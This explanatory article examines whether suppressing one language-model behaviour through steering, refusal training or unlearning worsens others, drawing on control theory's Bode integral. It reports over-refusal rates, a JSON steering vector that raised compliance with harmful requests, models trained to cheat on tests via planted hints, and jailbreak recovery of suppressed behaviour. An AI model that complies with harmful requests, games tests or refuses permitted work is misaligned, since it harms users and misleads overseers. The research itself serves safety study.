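# Does suppressing one unwanted behaviour in a language model push problems elsewhere?

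## How unwanted behaviour is suppressed in a language model

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often want to change one behaviour of a working model, such as to stop it from rambling or explaining how to make a weapon. Changing one behaviour often changes others. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built an adjustment meant only to make models answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. They derived it from harmless requests, such as listing three fruits. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, the adjustment raised the share of test answers that were valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but it also raised compliance with plainly harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

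JSON output was the target behaviour, the one the adjustment was meant to change. The extra compliance was a side effect, which is a change in any other behaviour, for better or worse. Developers have three main ways to suppress a behaviour. They can alter the model's internal numbers while it runs (activation steering), train it to decline certain requests (refusal training), or train it to stop showing certain knowledge (unlearning). All three can have side effects because of how a language model computes its answers.

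### Probabilities, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. After "The cat", it might give "sleeps" 30% and "jumps" 5%. A sampling rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again until the answer is complete. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the first few strongly affect the rest of the answer. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry" will probably continue as a refusal.

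As Braun (2026) explains in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a language model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. Each of the model's layers then revises the vector at every position, using other positions for context, and the model turns the final vector into next-token probabilities. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation, and it often holds more than a thousand numbers.

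Activations last for one run, and a new text produces new ones. The model computes them using its weights, a much larger set of numbers that stays the same between runs unless somebody trains the model further.

Many behaviours seem to correspond to directions among a model's activations. Each activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. If the points that precede long-winded answers lie mostly to one side of the points that precede terse ones, the direction from the terse points to the long-winded points is a verbosity direction. How far a point lies along that direction roughly indicates how long-winded the answer will be.

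The linear representation hypothesis is that language models represent features of text as directions in their activations. Braun distinguishes a weak version, that this is true of some features, from a strong version, that it is true of nearly all. The weak version has good support. Simple classifiers can detect sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, each from a single direction, and pushing activations along that direction changes the model's behaviour. Braun judges the strong version "almost certainly false" because some features share directions or lie along curves.

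The best-known safety example comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which reported one such direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The claim of a single direction now looks too strong, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found clearly different directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and declining because a request is incomplete.

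### Computing a direction

The usual recipe is the difference of means. A researcher collects pairs of prompts that differ only in the behaviour of interest, runs the model on all of them, and records one layer's activation at the last token of each prompt. With N pairs, where xᵢ⁺ is the activation with the behaviour and xᵢ the activation without it, the direction is the average difference, rescaled to length 1:

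d = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ), and v = d / ‖d‖

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to instructions about format and length. One pair of prompts asks for facts about Lionel Messi, first with no format specified and then in valid JSON. Averaging over many such pairs cancels the effect of the topic and leaves the effect of the instruction. Xiong and colleagues used the same method with 400 questions. The prompts need not come in matched pairs. Joad and colleagues averaged the activations for 32 prompts that call for refusal and for 32 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages.

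The arithmetic is easy to follow in a toy model whose activations hold only two numbers. Suppose a researcher asks the model two questions twice each, once requesting a long answer and once a short one.

| Question | Long answer requested | Short answer requested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 6) | (1, 3) | (4, 3) |
| B | (3, 7) | (1, 2) | (2, 5) |

The average difference is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the unit vector is v = (0.6, 0.8). The verbosity score of any activation h is the dot product h·v, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. The first activation in the table scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8. The two long-answer prompts average 7.6, and the two short-answer prompts average 2.6.

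### Steering by addition and by projection

Suppose a new question produces the activation h = (5, 5) in the toy model. This activation has a score of 7, so the model will give a long answer. A developer who wants a shorter one can use either of two operations.

Addition moves the activation a chosen distance along the direction:

h' = h + a v

With a = −4, the result is (5, 5) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8), which scores 3, close to the short-answer prompts. A positive a would make the model wordier. For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues calculated a separately for each activation, so that the score matched the average for prompts containing the instruction. In the toy case, the original score is 7 and the short-answer average is 2.6, so the same method would give a = 2.6 − 7 = −4.4. Raw values of a are hard to compare across models. Joad and colleagues, for example, used a strength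 of 100 on one model and 2.5 on another.

Projection removes the component along the direction altogether:

h' = h − (h·v) v

Here, projection gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. Projection requires no choice of strength, but it overshoots the short-answer prompts, whose scores are not 0. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of steering methods, includes a variant that avoids this by shifting activations toward the average score of the examples without the behaviour. Developers often apply addition at a single layer but projection at every layer, because a later layer could otherwise restore the component.

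The toy model also shows a side effect. Suppose its later layers decide how expert to sound from the first number alone. That number falls from 5 to 2.6 after the addition and to 0.8 after the projection, although neither operation was aimed at expertise. Something similar happens in real models. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that making a model more concise can also make it seem less expert. A behaviour that depended on the direction (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to v, would score 1 before and after both operations. It would be unaffected at this layer, though later layers could still mix the two directions.

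### Refusal training

Unlike steering, refusal training changes a model's weights. After pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, it will continue almost any text it is given. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared models at each stage of training and found almost no refusal at that point. Models began to refuse reliably with instruction tuning, the stage that teaches them to answer requests, but they also refused more harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

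Supervised training works from written examples, each of which pairs a request with the answer the developer wants: a refusal if the request is harmful, a normal answer if it is not. The loss, which is the number that training tries to lower, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the wanted answer. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and 0.5 gives about 0.7. Training software works out how each weight affects the loss and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the total as a weighted sum:

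loss = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless ones)

The developer sets α between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more emphasis on refusing, possibly at some cost in usefulness.

Reinforcement learning from preferences starts from comparisons. People see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the weights to maximise

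average score − β × drift

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how much weight drift gets. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts supervised tuning with reinforcement learning mainly by the scale at which each works. Supervised tuning teaches the model token by token to produce text like its examples, while reinforcement learning judges whole answers. Reinforcement learning can also show the model what to avoid, which is its appeal for suppressing a behaviour.

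Direct preference optimisation gets a similar result with less machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the loss is

−log σ( β × [ log(P(A)/P₀(A)) − log(P(B)/P₀(B)) ] )

P is the probability under the model in training, and P₀ is the probability under the starting model. The loss falls when A's probability rises relative to B's, compared with the starting model. In safety training, A, the preferred answer, is a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) considered using refusals written by people, but instead used ones the model wrote itself under a special instruction.

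Developers can train models to give safe responses other than refusals. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the approach OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, which trains the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. The page gives the example of a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework, which could come from a hobbyist or from somebody building a bomb.

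### Unlearning

Unlearning also retrains the weights, but it is used to remove knowledge. The developer assembles a forget set of text containing what the model should no longer show, and a retain set of text on which it should behave as before. Training usually lowers a weighted sum of two losses, one for each set. *Leak@k* (2025) describes the forget loss as a way to remove the influence of the unwanted text, and the retain loss as a way to preserve the model's overall usefulness.

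The simplest forget loss is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that each step makes the forget-set text less likely. It has no built-in stopping point, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) notes that it can end in a catastrophic collapse of the model. Negative preference optimisation, a relative of the preference method just described, uses only the rejected answer and makes smaller updates as the text becomes less likely. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) gives the size of each update as proportional to σ(βr), where r is the logarithm of the text's current probability divided by its original probability. With β = 1, this factor is 0.5 at the start, when r is 0, and falls to about 0.001 once the text is a thousand times less likely, by which point the updates have almost stopped.

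A third method, representation misdirection, works on activations during training. With h for the activation of the model in training and h₀ for that of a frozen copy of the original, its loss is

‖h(forget) − c u‖² + α × ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

The vector u is a random direction, and c scales it. The first term pushes activations on forget-set text towards a point unrelated to the text's meaning, and the second keeps activations on retain-set text where they were. The formula resembles steering, but the method changes the model's weights.

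Unlearning overlaps with refusal training. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a standard unlearning method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set, which is also refusal training.

The retain loss is typically either the ordinary prediction loss on retained text or a penalty for drifting from the original model's probabilities.

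### Why a change reaches other behaviours

A steering vector affects a model only in the runs where the developer applies it, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Refusal training changes the weights, so it affects every later run. It usually changes all the weights, though *RISA* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, lists one method that fine-tunes a single layer. Unlearning also changes the weights, but it aims to remove the knowledge stored in them, not just make the model less likely to reveal it. It is uncertain whether unlearning achieves this. Two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, both measure the probability the model assigns to particular passages, and a model could stop producing a passage while keeping most of the information needed to reconstruct it.

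Steering usually does not depend on what the user asks. Ong and colleagues, for instance, apply their vectors at every token of the prompt and the answer, and every later layer computes from the altered numbers. This may explain the JSON case, because steering towards JSON makes the reply open with a bracket instead of a word like "Sorry", which tends to begin a refusal. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens, where the reply becomes either a refusal or an answer. Once a reply has begun as a data structure, the most likely continuation is more data, even if the request was harmful.

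Training a model to suppress one behaviour also affects others that use the same weights. The weights that produce a refusal to describe a bomb also help to produce a recipe for bread, so a training step on the refusal changes the weights used for both. Developers limit these side effects by adding harmless examples, a drift penalty or a retain set. These safeguards preserve the model's behaviour only on the text they cover and on text that closely resembles it. How far any other behaviour shifts depends on how much of the model's internal computation it shares with the target behaviour.

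## Four meanings of pushing a problem elsewhere

The JSON adjustment fixed one behaviour and worsened another, but this doesn't show that every fix does the same. The idea that suppression pushes a problem elsewhere can mean four different things, which people often confuse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, defines the "safety tax" as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which treats a common finding as a universal rule. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that usefulness must suffer.

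| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation law | Total harm stays constant, so a decrease in one place always brings an equal increase elsewhere | One intervention that lowers the total |
| Tradeoff frontier | With given means, the best results on one goal require worse results on another | One setting of those means that gives the best available result on both goals |
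| Interference | Side effects are common, because behaviours depend on the same internal representations | A broad sample of interventions with few side effects, or side effects that persist when researchers hold the shared representations constant |
| Substitution | A suppressed behaviour returns in another form, because the aim behind it survives | No rise in other behaviours that serve the same aim, compared with a model that had no such intervention |

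The table runs from the strongest claim to the weakest. A conservation law would guarantee a tradeoff, since a developer could never reduce harm in one place without adding it in another. But a tradeoff can exist without a conservation law. For example, a developer might prevent a hundred harmful answers but cause one needless refusal, which is a tradeoff with a large net gain. Interference is a weaker claim still, because a side effect can be an improvement.

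Substitution is the narrowest claim, since it applies only when the suppressed behaviour served an aim that remains afterwards. The aim may be a user's, as when somebody rephrases a refused request, or it may be something that training rewards, such as a high test score. Overusing semicolons probably serves no aim, so training a model to stop should not produce a substitute.

A new setting that improves both goals does not by itself refute a tradeoff frontier. The old setting may have fallen short of the frontier, and a tradeoff could still appear with further improvement.

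### Conservation laws in machine learning

Machine learning does have a conservation law. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that if a learning algorithm does better than chance in some situations, it must do worse than chance by the same total amount in others. Suppose an algorithm must label two new emails as spam or harmless. Both could be spam, both could be harmless, or there could be one of each, in either order. An algorithm that guesses "harmless" twice gets 0, 2, 1 and 1 labels right in these four cases, an average of one out of two. Every other pair of guesses has the same average.

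This depends on counting the four possibilities equally. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted the theorem but argued that equal counting is relevant only in a uniformly random world. If both emails are harmless 70% of the time and each other combination occurs 10% of the time, guessing "harmless" for both gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.6 of 2 labels right on average, or 80%. Guessing "spam" for both gets 20%. Real data are much closer to this uneven case than to the uniform one. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, showed that real datasets contain far more regularity than random ones, and that neural networks favour simple regularities. The theorem is true, but it puts no useful limit on how well a model can do on the problems people give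 it.

AIhub's *a first principles theory of neural network generalization* (2021) explains another exact law, which holds for kernel regression, a simpler relative of neural networks. Each basic pattern in the data has a "learnability", a score for how well the method learns it. These scores add up to the number of training examples, so with 100 examples the method has 100 units of learnability to divide among all patterns. This law states the quantity, its total and the method explicitly, and a conservation law for harm in language models would need to do the same. Bode's theorem, from control engineering, does this for sensitivity to disturbances, which is why it has inspired the comparison.

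### Adding up harm

Anyone who says that total harm stays constant needs a way to calculate it. A simple version is

H = Σ_b w_b Σ_x p(x) h_b(x)

where h_b(x) is the probability that the model shows unwanted behaviour b on prompt x, p(x) is the share of all prompts that are x, and w_b is how bad one instance of b is. Experiments can estimate h. Somebody has to choose w, and p depends on who uses the model.

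These choices can decide the result. Suppose refusal training cuts the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, from 20% to 5%, but raises over-refusal from 4% to 8% of harmless requests. If 100 out of every 100,000 requests are harmful, the training prevents 15 harmful answers and adds 3,996 needless refusals. Total harm falls only if a harmful answer is more than about 266 times as bad as a needless refusal. If half the requests are harmful, as in some test sets, the same training prevents 7,500 harmful answers and adds 2,000 needless refusals. Total harm then falls even if a harmful answer is a third as bad as a needless refusal.

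If a single fix has one benefit and one cost, we can always choose weights that make the two cancel exactly. In the first scenario, a weight of 266 does this. So a conservation law is meaningful only if its proponents set the weights in advance and the weighted total stays constant for every intervention.

Using percentage changes does not solve this problem. In *From Defender to Devil?*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences on nine risks measured on different scales, and reported the change in each risk as a percentage of its starting value. These percentages can be compared, but they cannot be added up to a total. In the example above, attack success falls by 75% and over-refusal rises by 100%, whatever the mix of requests.

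*Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes a safety intervention in groups of agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The intervention improved the study's main safety index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but worsened it by 0.77 in Japanese. Whether it helps overall depends partly on how much of the work is in each language.

### The argument that a cost is inevitable

The case for inevitability rests on five premises:

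1. A model has limited capacity.
2. Different behaviours share that capacity.
3. An intervention cannot change one behaviour alone.
4. The resulting change in other behaviours is harmful.
5. No better method could avoid it.

A model has a finite number of weights, so its capacity is limited, but the limit forces a trade-off only if the model has reached it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) measured how often Google's Gemma models wrongly declined to answer questions in a reasoning test. In the smaller models, instruction tuning added roughly one percentage point of wrongful abstention for each point of accuracy it gained. In the larger ones, with 26 and 31 billion weights, the increase per point was close to zero. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports that a similar trade-off disappeared between generations of Alibaba's Qwen models of about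 the same size. It attributes this to better training data, though other parts of the training changed as well.

Behaviours share weights and activations to different degrees. In the previous section's toy model, a behaviour that depended on a direction at right angles to the steering vector did not change at that layer. Partial sharing is enough to make interference common, but interference would be inevitable only if every target behaviour overlapped with something else that matters.

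The premise that an intervention cannot act on one behaviour alone has some mathematical support. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds on how steering affects alignment (the balance of wanted over unwanted answers) and helpfulness (the probability of answering a question correctly). The bound on helpfulness assumes that steering adds random noise to the scores of likely answers to unrelated questions. The paper's experiments supported this assumption, but it describes particular steering vectors, and the bound would not apply to a method that avoided the noise. Developers can also make an intervention operate only on a certain kind of request.

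The trouble with the fourth premise is that a side effect is not necessarily harmful, so each one has to be judged case by case. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared a Llama model with a version trained on step-by-step reasoning from another model, DeepSeek-R1. The retrained version reasoned more explicitly, as intended, but it also rejected harm and deception more consistently. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) found that interventions with similar effects on a target value could shift other values in very different ways.

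The premise that no better method exists is the hardest to defend, because it covers methods that nobody has invented. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints, then compared six ways to stop them. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gradient ascent left a cheating rate of 44.7%, and supervised training left 5.9%. A new method, PEARL, uses reinforcement learning that sometimes starts the model partway through a cheating answer and rewards it for recovering. It cut the rate to 2.0%. Accuracy on questions without hints was then 58.7%, compared with 57.5% before the model learned to cheat, a difference within the margin of error. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, PEARL still left accuracy about four points below the original. The better method therefore removed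 the measured loss of accuracy in one model but only part of it in the other.

Even if all five premises held, they would show only that every intervention causes some loss. A conservation law would also require the loss to equal the benefit. In the analysis by Wolf and colleagues, weak steering improves alignment in proportion to its strength, while helpfulness falls with the square of the strength. Halving the strength therefore halves the benefit but cuts the loss to a quarter. Because the ratio of loss to benefit changes with strength, even a theorem that guarantees a loss can leave room for a net gain.

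### Four test cases

Suppose a developer changes a model so that it refuses everything. Before the change, it complied with 30 of 100 harmful requests and answered all 900 harmless ones. Its errors therefore rise from 30 answers to harmful requests to 900 refusals of harmless ones. This is an extreme point on a tradeoff between safety and usefulness. It isn't evidence for a conservation law, which would keep the total number of errors constant. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives a similar example, a model that never states a falsehood because its only output is "I am a language model". A crude method can always make a model much less useful, so developers can learn little from these examples about careful methods.

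A filter that blocks any answer containing one exact sentence leaves all other answers alone, so it is a counterexample to the premise that no intervention can act on one behaviour alone. Paraphrases of the sentence still get through, but this counts as substitution only if they become more common after the filter is added. If the model produced them just as often before, the filter has merely missed them. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a real case of such incomplete suppression. An edit stopped a model from reciting a memorised passage when the model always chose the most probable next token, but a search that kept the five best partial answers at each step recovered the passage exactly. Nothing in this example suggests that the edit made some other behaviour worse.

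A third fix, aimed at insults, also makes a model more accurate. This welcome side effect fits the interference claim. It would refute a conservation law only if no other harm had risen by the same amount, so the developer has to keep checking for one. For example, Meng and colleagues tested Beaver-7B, a safety-trained model. Compared with the model it came from, it failed to refuse requests for private information 83% less often and made 31% fewer errors in recognising stereotypes, but it leaked email addresses 3% more often.

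Finally, a fix may have side effects that nobody measures. Pope and colleagues looked for such effects in a Llama 2 model that had undergone unlearning of the Harry Potter books. One language model proposed differences between the original and altered models, and another checked whether it could use each difference to tell the two models' new answers apart. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 proposed differences passed the check. On prompts that asked the models to complete descriptions, often of people, about 10 of 50 passed, because the altered model was vaguer and less accurate. The effect was mild, but a developer who used only the personality and values prompts would have recorded no side effects.

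### Making the claim testable

Tests can miss side effects, so clean results never prove that a fix made nothing else worse. That doesn't mean something else must have become worse. If someone answers every negative result by saying that the problem must be somewhere else, no observation could refute their claim. A testable version of the claim specifies in advance which behaviours should worsen, by how much, on which prompts and compared with what.

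Psychotherapists have had a similar dispute. Critics of behaviour therapy held that treating a symptom without treating its underlying cause would only produce a new symptom. In *An Empirical Examination of Symptom Substitution Associated With Behavior Therapy*, Peterson, McGuire and colleagues (2016) set out what would count as evidence. Researchers must record existing symptoms before treatment, the new symptom must appear within a set period, and it must exceed normal fluctuation. They applied these rules to 228 people with tic disorders, whom earlier trials had randomly assigned to behaviour therapy or supportive therapy. Some participants developed new tics, but those given behaviour therapy were no more likely to than those given supportive therapy. Without the comparison group, researchers could easily have mistaken those tics for substitution. For a language model, a suitable comparison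 might be a copy that gets the same amount of training on unrelated text.

Criminologists ask whether extra policing in one place just moves crime around the corner. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 78 tests, of which 62 reported notable reductions in crime. Where researchers also measured the surrounding areas, the benefits were more likely to spread there than the crime was to move there. Even when some crime does move, the policy may be worthwhile. CREST, a British centre for security research, advises practitioners in *the unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* to compare the harm an intervention produces with the harm it prevents. This research isn't evidence about language models, but the same reasoning applies. If a tenth of a suppressed behaviour returns in another form, some substitution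 has occurred, but the total has still fallen, so unwanted behaviour isn't conserved.

### The hypothesis that suppressed behaviour stays recoverable

One position close to the substitution claim holds that safety training hides harmful behaviour without removing what produces it. Models learn from internet text how people deceive, gain power and resist interference. On this view, safety training stops a model from acting on that knowledge in most situations but leaves it in the weights, so a rephrased request or a role-play can bring the behaviour back. The proposed remedy is training text that presents harmful reasoning together with somebody recognising and rejecting it. The hypothesis comes with predictions:

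- When an adversarial prompt activates harmful reasoning in a conventionally trained model, the corrective response should stay mostly inactive. In a model trained on the paired text, both should become active.
- Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, should work less often on the model trained on paired text.
- A trigger for a hidden behaviour should also activate that model's recognition of the behaviour.

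The hypothesis is wrong if the two kinds of training produce the same internal pattern, so it is far more testable than a claim that the problem could appear anywhere. It also predicts less than a conservation law does, since a behaviour can remain recoverable without any other behaviour getting worse.

The evidence so far is suggestive. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that some studies of selected models fit the idea that training changes refusals more readily than knowledge, but that they do not show that reasoning stays the same. How easily a suppressed behaviour returns also seems to depend on how it was suppressed. He and colleagues suppressed broadly harmful behaviour in GPT-OSS-20B, then retrained the model on 18,000 examples of the insecure code that had caused the behaviour. The share of harmful answers rose to 14.8% after supervised suppression but stayed below 2% after PEARL, which, like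 the proposed remedy, exposes the model to bad reasoning and teaches it to recover. However, a low rate does not prove that the underlying representation is gone, and retraining may teach a behaviour afresh instead of reviving it.

Adding paired text looks practical. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to pretraining improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general abilities, although it did not test this pairing. A fair test would give a comparison model the same amount of ordinary safety text, because any extra safety data might make jailbreaks less effective.

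## Bode's theorem on the cost of suppression in feedback systems

Bode's theorem applies to feedback systems, which measure their own output and correct it. The theorem implies that in many of these systems, weakening disturbances at some frequencies strengthens them at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, published the original version of the theorem in a 1945 book on amplifiers.

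### Feedback and sensitivity

A heating system is a simple example. A thermometer measures the temperature of a room, and a controller adjusts the heater in proportion to the error, the gap between the actual and the wanted temperature. Disturbances push the temperature off target at different frequencies. The weather may cycle over a day, while people using the door may let in cold air every few minutes.

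The loop gain, L, is the size of the correction for each unit of error. Suppose that L is 3, and that a cold spell would lower the temperature by 4 degrees if the heater did not respond. With feedback, the room ends up only 1 degree too cold, because an error of 1 degree produces a correction of 3. In general, a disturbance d leaves an error e = d − Le. Solving for e gives the sensitivity, S, which is the share of the disturbance that remains:

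S = e/d = 1/(1 + L)

With L = 3, the sensitivity is 1/4.

Heaters take time to respond, so the correction for a fluctuating disturbance arrives late. Engineers account for this by treating L as a complex number, whose size gives the strength of the correction and whose angle gives the lag. A lag of half a cycle makes L negative, because the heater is then hottest when the room is too warm. If L = −0.5, then S = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and feedback doubles the disturbance. S is usually complex too. Feedback shrinks a disturbance if the size of S, written |S|, is below 1, and amplifies it if |S| is above 1.

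### What the theorem states

Suppose that the heater and the room each warm up gradually, covering 63% of the way to a new level in one minute. The loop gain is then

L(s) = k/(s + 1)²

where k is the strength of the correction for a constant error. To find L at a frequency ω, we replace s with jω, where j is √−1. Here ω is in radians per minute, and one full cycle is 2π radians.

A pole is a value of s at which L becomes infinite, and a zero is a value at which L is 0. This L has two poles, both at −1, and no zeros. The poles describe how the system moves without feedback. A pole p corresponds to a motion proportional to e^(pt) at time t, which dies out if the real part of p is negative. If the real part is positive, the motion grows and the pole is called unstable. A stick balanced upright on a hand has an unstable pole, and a shorter stick has a larger pole and falls faster.

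Schuster (2025), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, gives the theorem in its modern form:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × Σ Re(pᵢ)

The sum on the right covers the real parts of L's unstable poles. If L has none, the integral is zero. *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* (Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin, 1997) credits Freudenberg and Looze (1985) with extending the theorem to unstable systems.

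Bode's theorem uses the logarithm of the factor by which feedback changes disturbances at each frequency. Since ln(1/2) = −0.69 and ln 2 = 0.69, halving disturbances over one band of frequencies exactly offsets doubling them over another band of the same width. An unstable pole makes the total of these logarithms across all frequencies positive, so amplification must outweigh suppression.

The theorem has four conditions. The system must be linear, so that doubling every input doubles every output. It must be time-invariant, so that it responds the same way whenever a disturbance arrives. It must be stable with feedback connected. L must be a ratio of polynomials with at least two more poles than zeros. Researchers have derived related limits for some nonlinear systems and for systems whose controller has limited information.

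In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to fellow control engineers, Stein (1989) focused on the limits the theorem sets for designers. In the printed text, Stein (2003) calls the theorem a conservation law and proposes the name "dirt" for the conserved quantity, which has no name. He compares a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it.

### A worked example

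In the heating system, a larger k suppresses slow disturbances more strongly. The sensitivity is

S(s) = (s + 1)² / ((s + 1)² + k)

and its values for two settings of k are as follows.

| | k = 3 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to a constant disturbance | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| Frequency above which feedback amplifies | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| Highest sensitivity | 1.32 | 1.73 |
| Frequency of highest sensitivity | 2.45 | 3.32 |
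| Integral of ln\|S\| where feedback suppresses | −1.25 | −2.76 |
| Integral of ln\|S\| where feedback amplifies | 1.25 | 2.76 |

With k = 3, feedback cuts the effect of a long cold spell to a quarter, but it makes fluctuations that repeat every two and a half minutes (a frequency of 2.45) about 32% larger. With k = 8, feedback reduces the effect of the cold spell further, but the worst amplification rises to 73%. The positive and negative areas cancel in both cases, as the theorem requires.

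### Why the total stays fixed

Bode worked with integrals of complex functions. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, take a more elementary route, which relates the integral to how far feedback moves the poles. If L is a fraction N/D of two polynomials, then

S = 1/(1 + N/D) = D/(D + N)

The roots of D are the poles without feedback, and the roots of D + N are the poles with feedback. If D begins with sⁿ, the coefficient of sⁿ⁻¹ is minus the sum of the roots. If L has at least two more poles than zeros, the highest power in N is at most sⁿ⁻², so adding N leaves this coefficient unchanged. Feedback can therefore move the individual poles but not change their sum. In the heating system with k = 3, feedback moves the two poles from −1 to −1 ± 1.73j, and their sum stays at −2.

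The integral depends only on the real parts of the poles. If feedback moves a real pole from −a to −b, with a and b both positive, the move contributes

∫₀^∞ ½ ln((ω² + a²)/(ω² + b²)) dω = (π/2)(a − b)

Complex poles come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the same rule applies to their real parts. When every pole is stable, the values of a and the values of b have the same total, so their contributions cancel. An unstable pole at +p has the same effect on |S| as a stable one at −p, but it adds p to the sum of the poles instead of subtracting it. This difference of 2p, multiplied by π/2, gives the πp in the theorem.

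Geometry also explains why amplification has to occur somewhere. The size of 1 + L is the distance between L and the point −1, so feedback amplifies a disturbance whenever L is less than 1 away from that point. Schuster notes that two excess poles guarantee this at some frequency. At high frequencies they delay the correction by almost half a cycle, which puts L on the same side of zero as −1.

### Systems that escape the law

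If the heater responded at once and only the room warmed gradually, the loop gain with k = 3 would be L = 3/(s + 1), which has one excess pole. Feedback would still cut the effect of a cold spell to a quarter, but it would not amplify disturbances at any frequency, because the correction never lags by more than a quarter of a cycle. The integral is −3π/2, which means a net reduction.

This gain arises because, with one excess pole, N contains a term in sⁿ⁻¹, so feedback changes the sum of the poles. Here it moves the single pole from −1 to −4.

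Emami-Naeini and de Roover give another example:

L(s) = (s + 1)/s²

This could describe a frictionless cart whose controller responds to its position and speed. L has two poles and one zero, and the integral is −π/2. Feedback amplifies disturbances above a frequency of 1 by up to 15%, but its suppression of slower disturbances more than makes up for this.

Real systems rarely have this advantage. Stein points out that the law holds whenever the controlled system and the controller both have finite bandwidth (their responses fade at high frequencies), because each then adds at least one excess pole. Seron and colleagues prove that adding a pure delay of any length to a loop with one excess pole also returns the integral to the value in Bode's theorem, provided the system remains stable.

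Some delays have the opposite effect. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2025) analyses a controller for disturbances that nearly repeat themselves, as vibrations in a machine often do. The controller uses time delays to predict the next repetition. Its loop gain is not a ratio of polynomials, so the classical theorem does not cover it, and the integral is negative, meaning that suppression outweighs amplification overall. Muramatsu also proves that feedback never amplifies at a frequency where L lags or leads by at most a quarter of a cycle. With some settings, though, the controller does not meet this condition and amplifies some disturbances, even though the integral is still negative.

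### Where the cost falls

Even when the theorem fixes the integral, the height of the peak can vary. A system that halves disturbances over one band could offset this by doubling them over a band of equal width, or by amplifying them by 7% over a band ten times as wide.

The cart shows that the amplification the law requires can be small at every frequency. If the cart's controller has a lag of a hundredth of a second, L gains a second excess pole and the integral rises from −π/2 to 0, so the law applies in full. Yet the lag raises the sensitivity by little more than 1% at any frequency, because the increase is spread over a range that extends past 100 radians per second.

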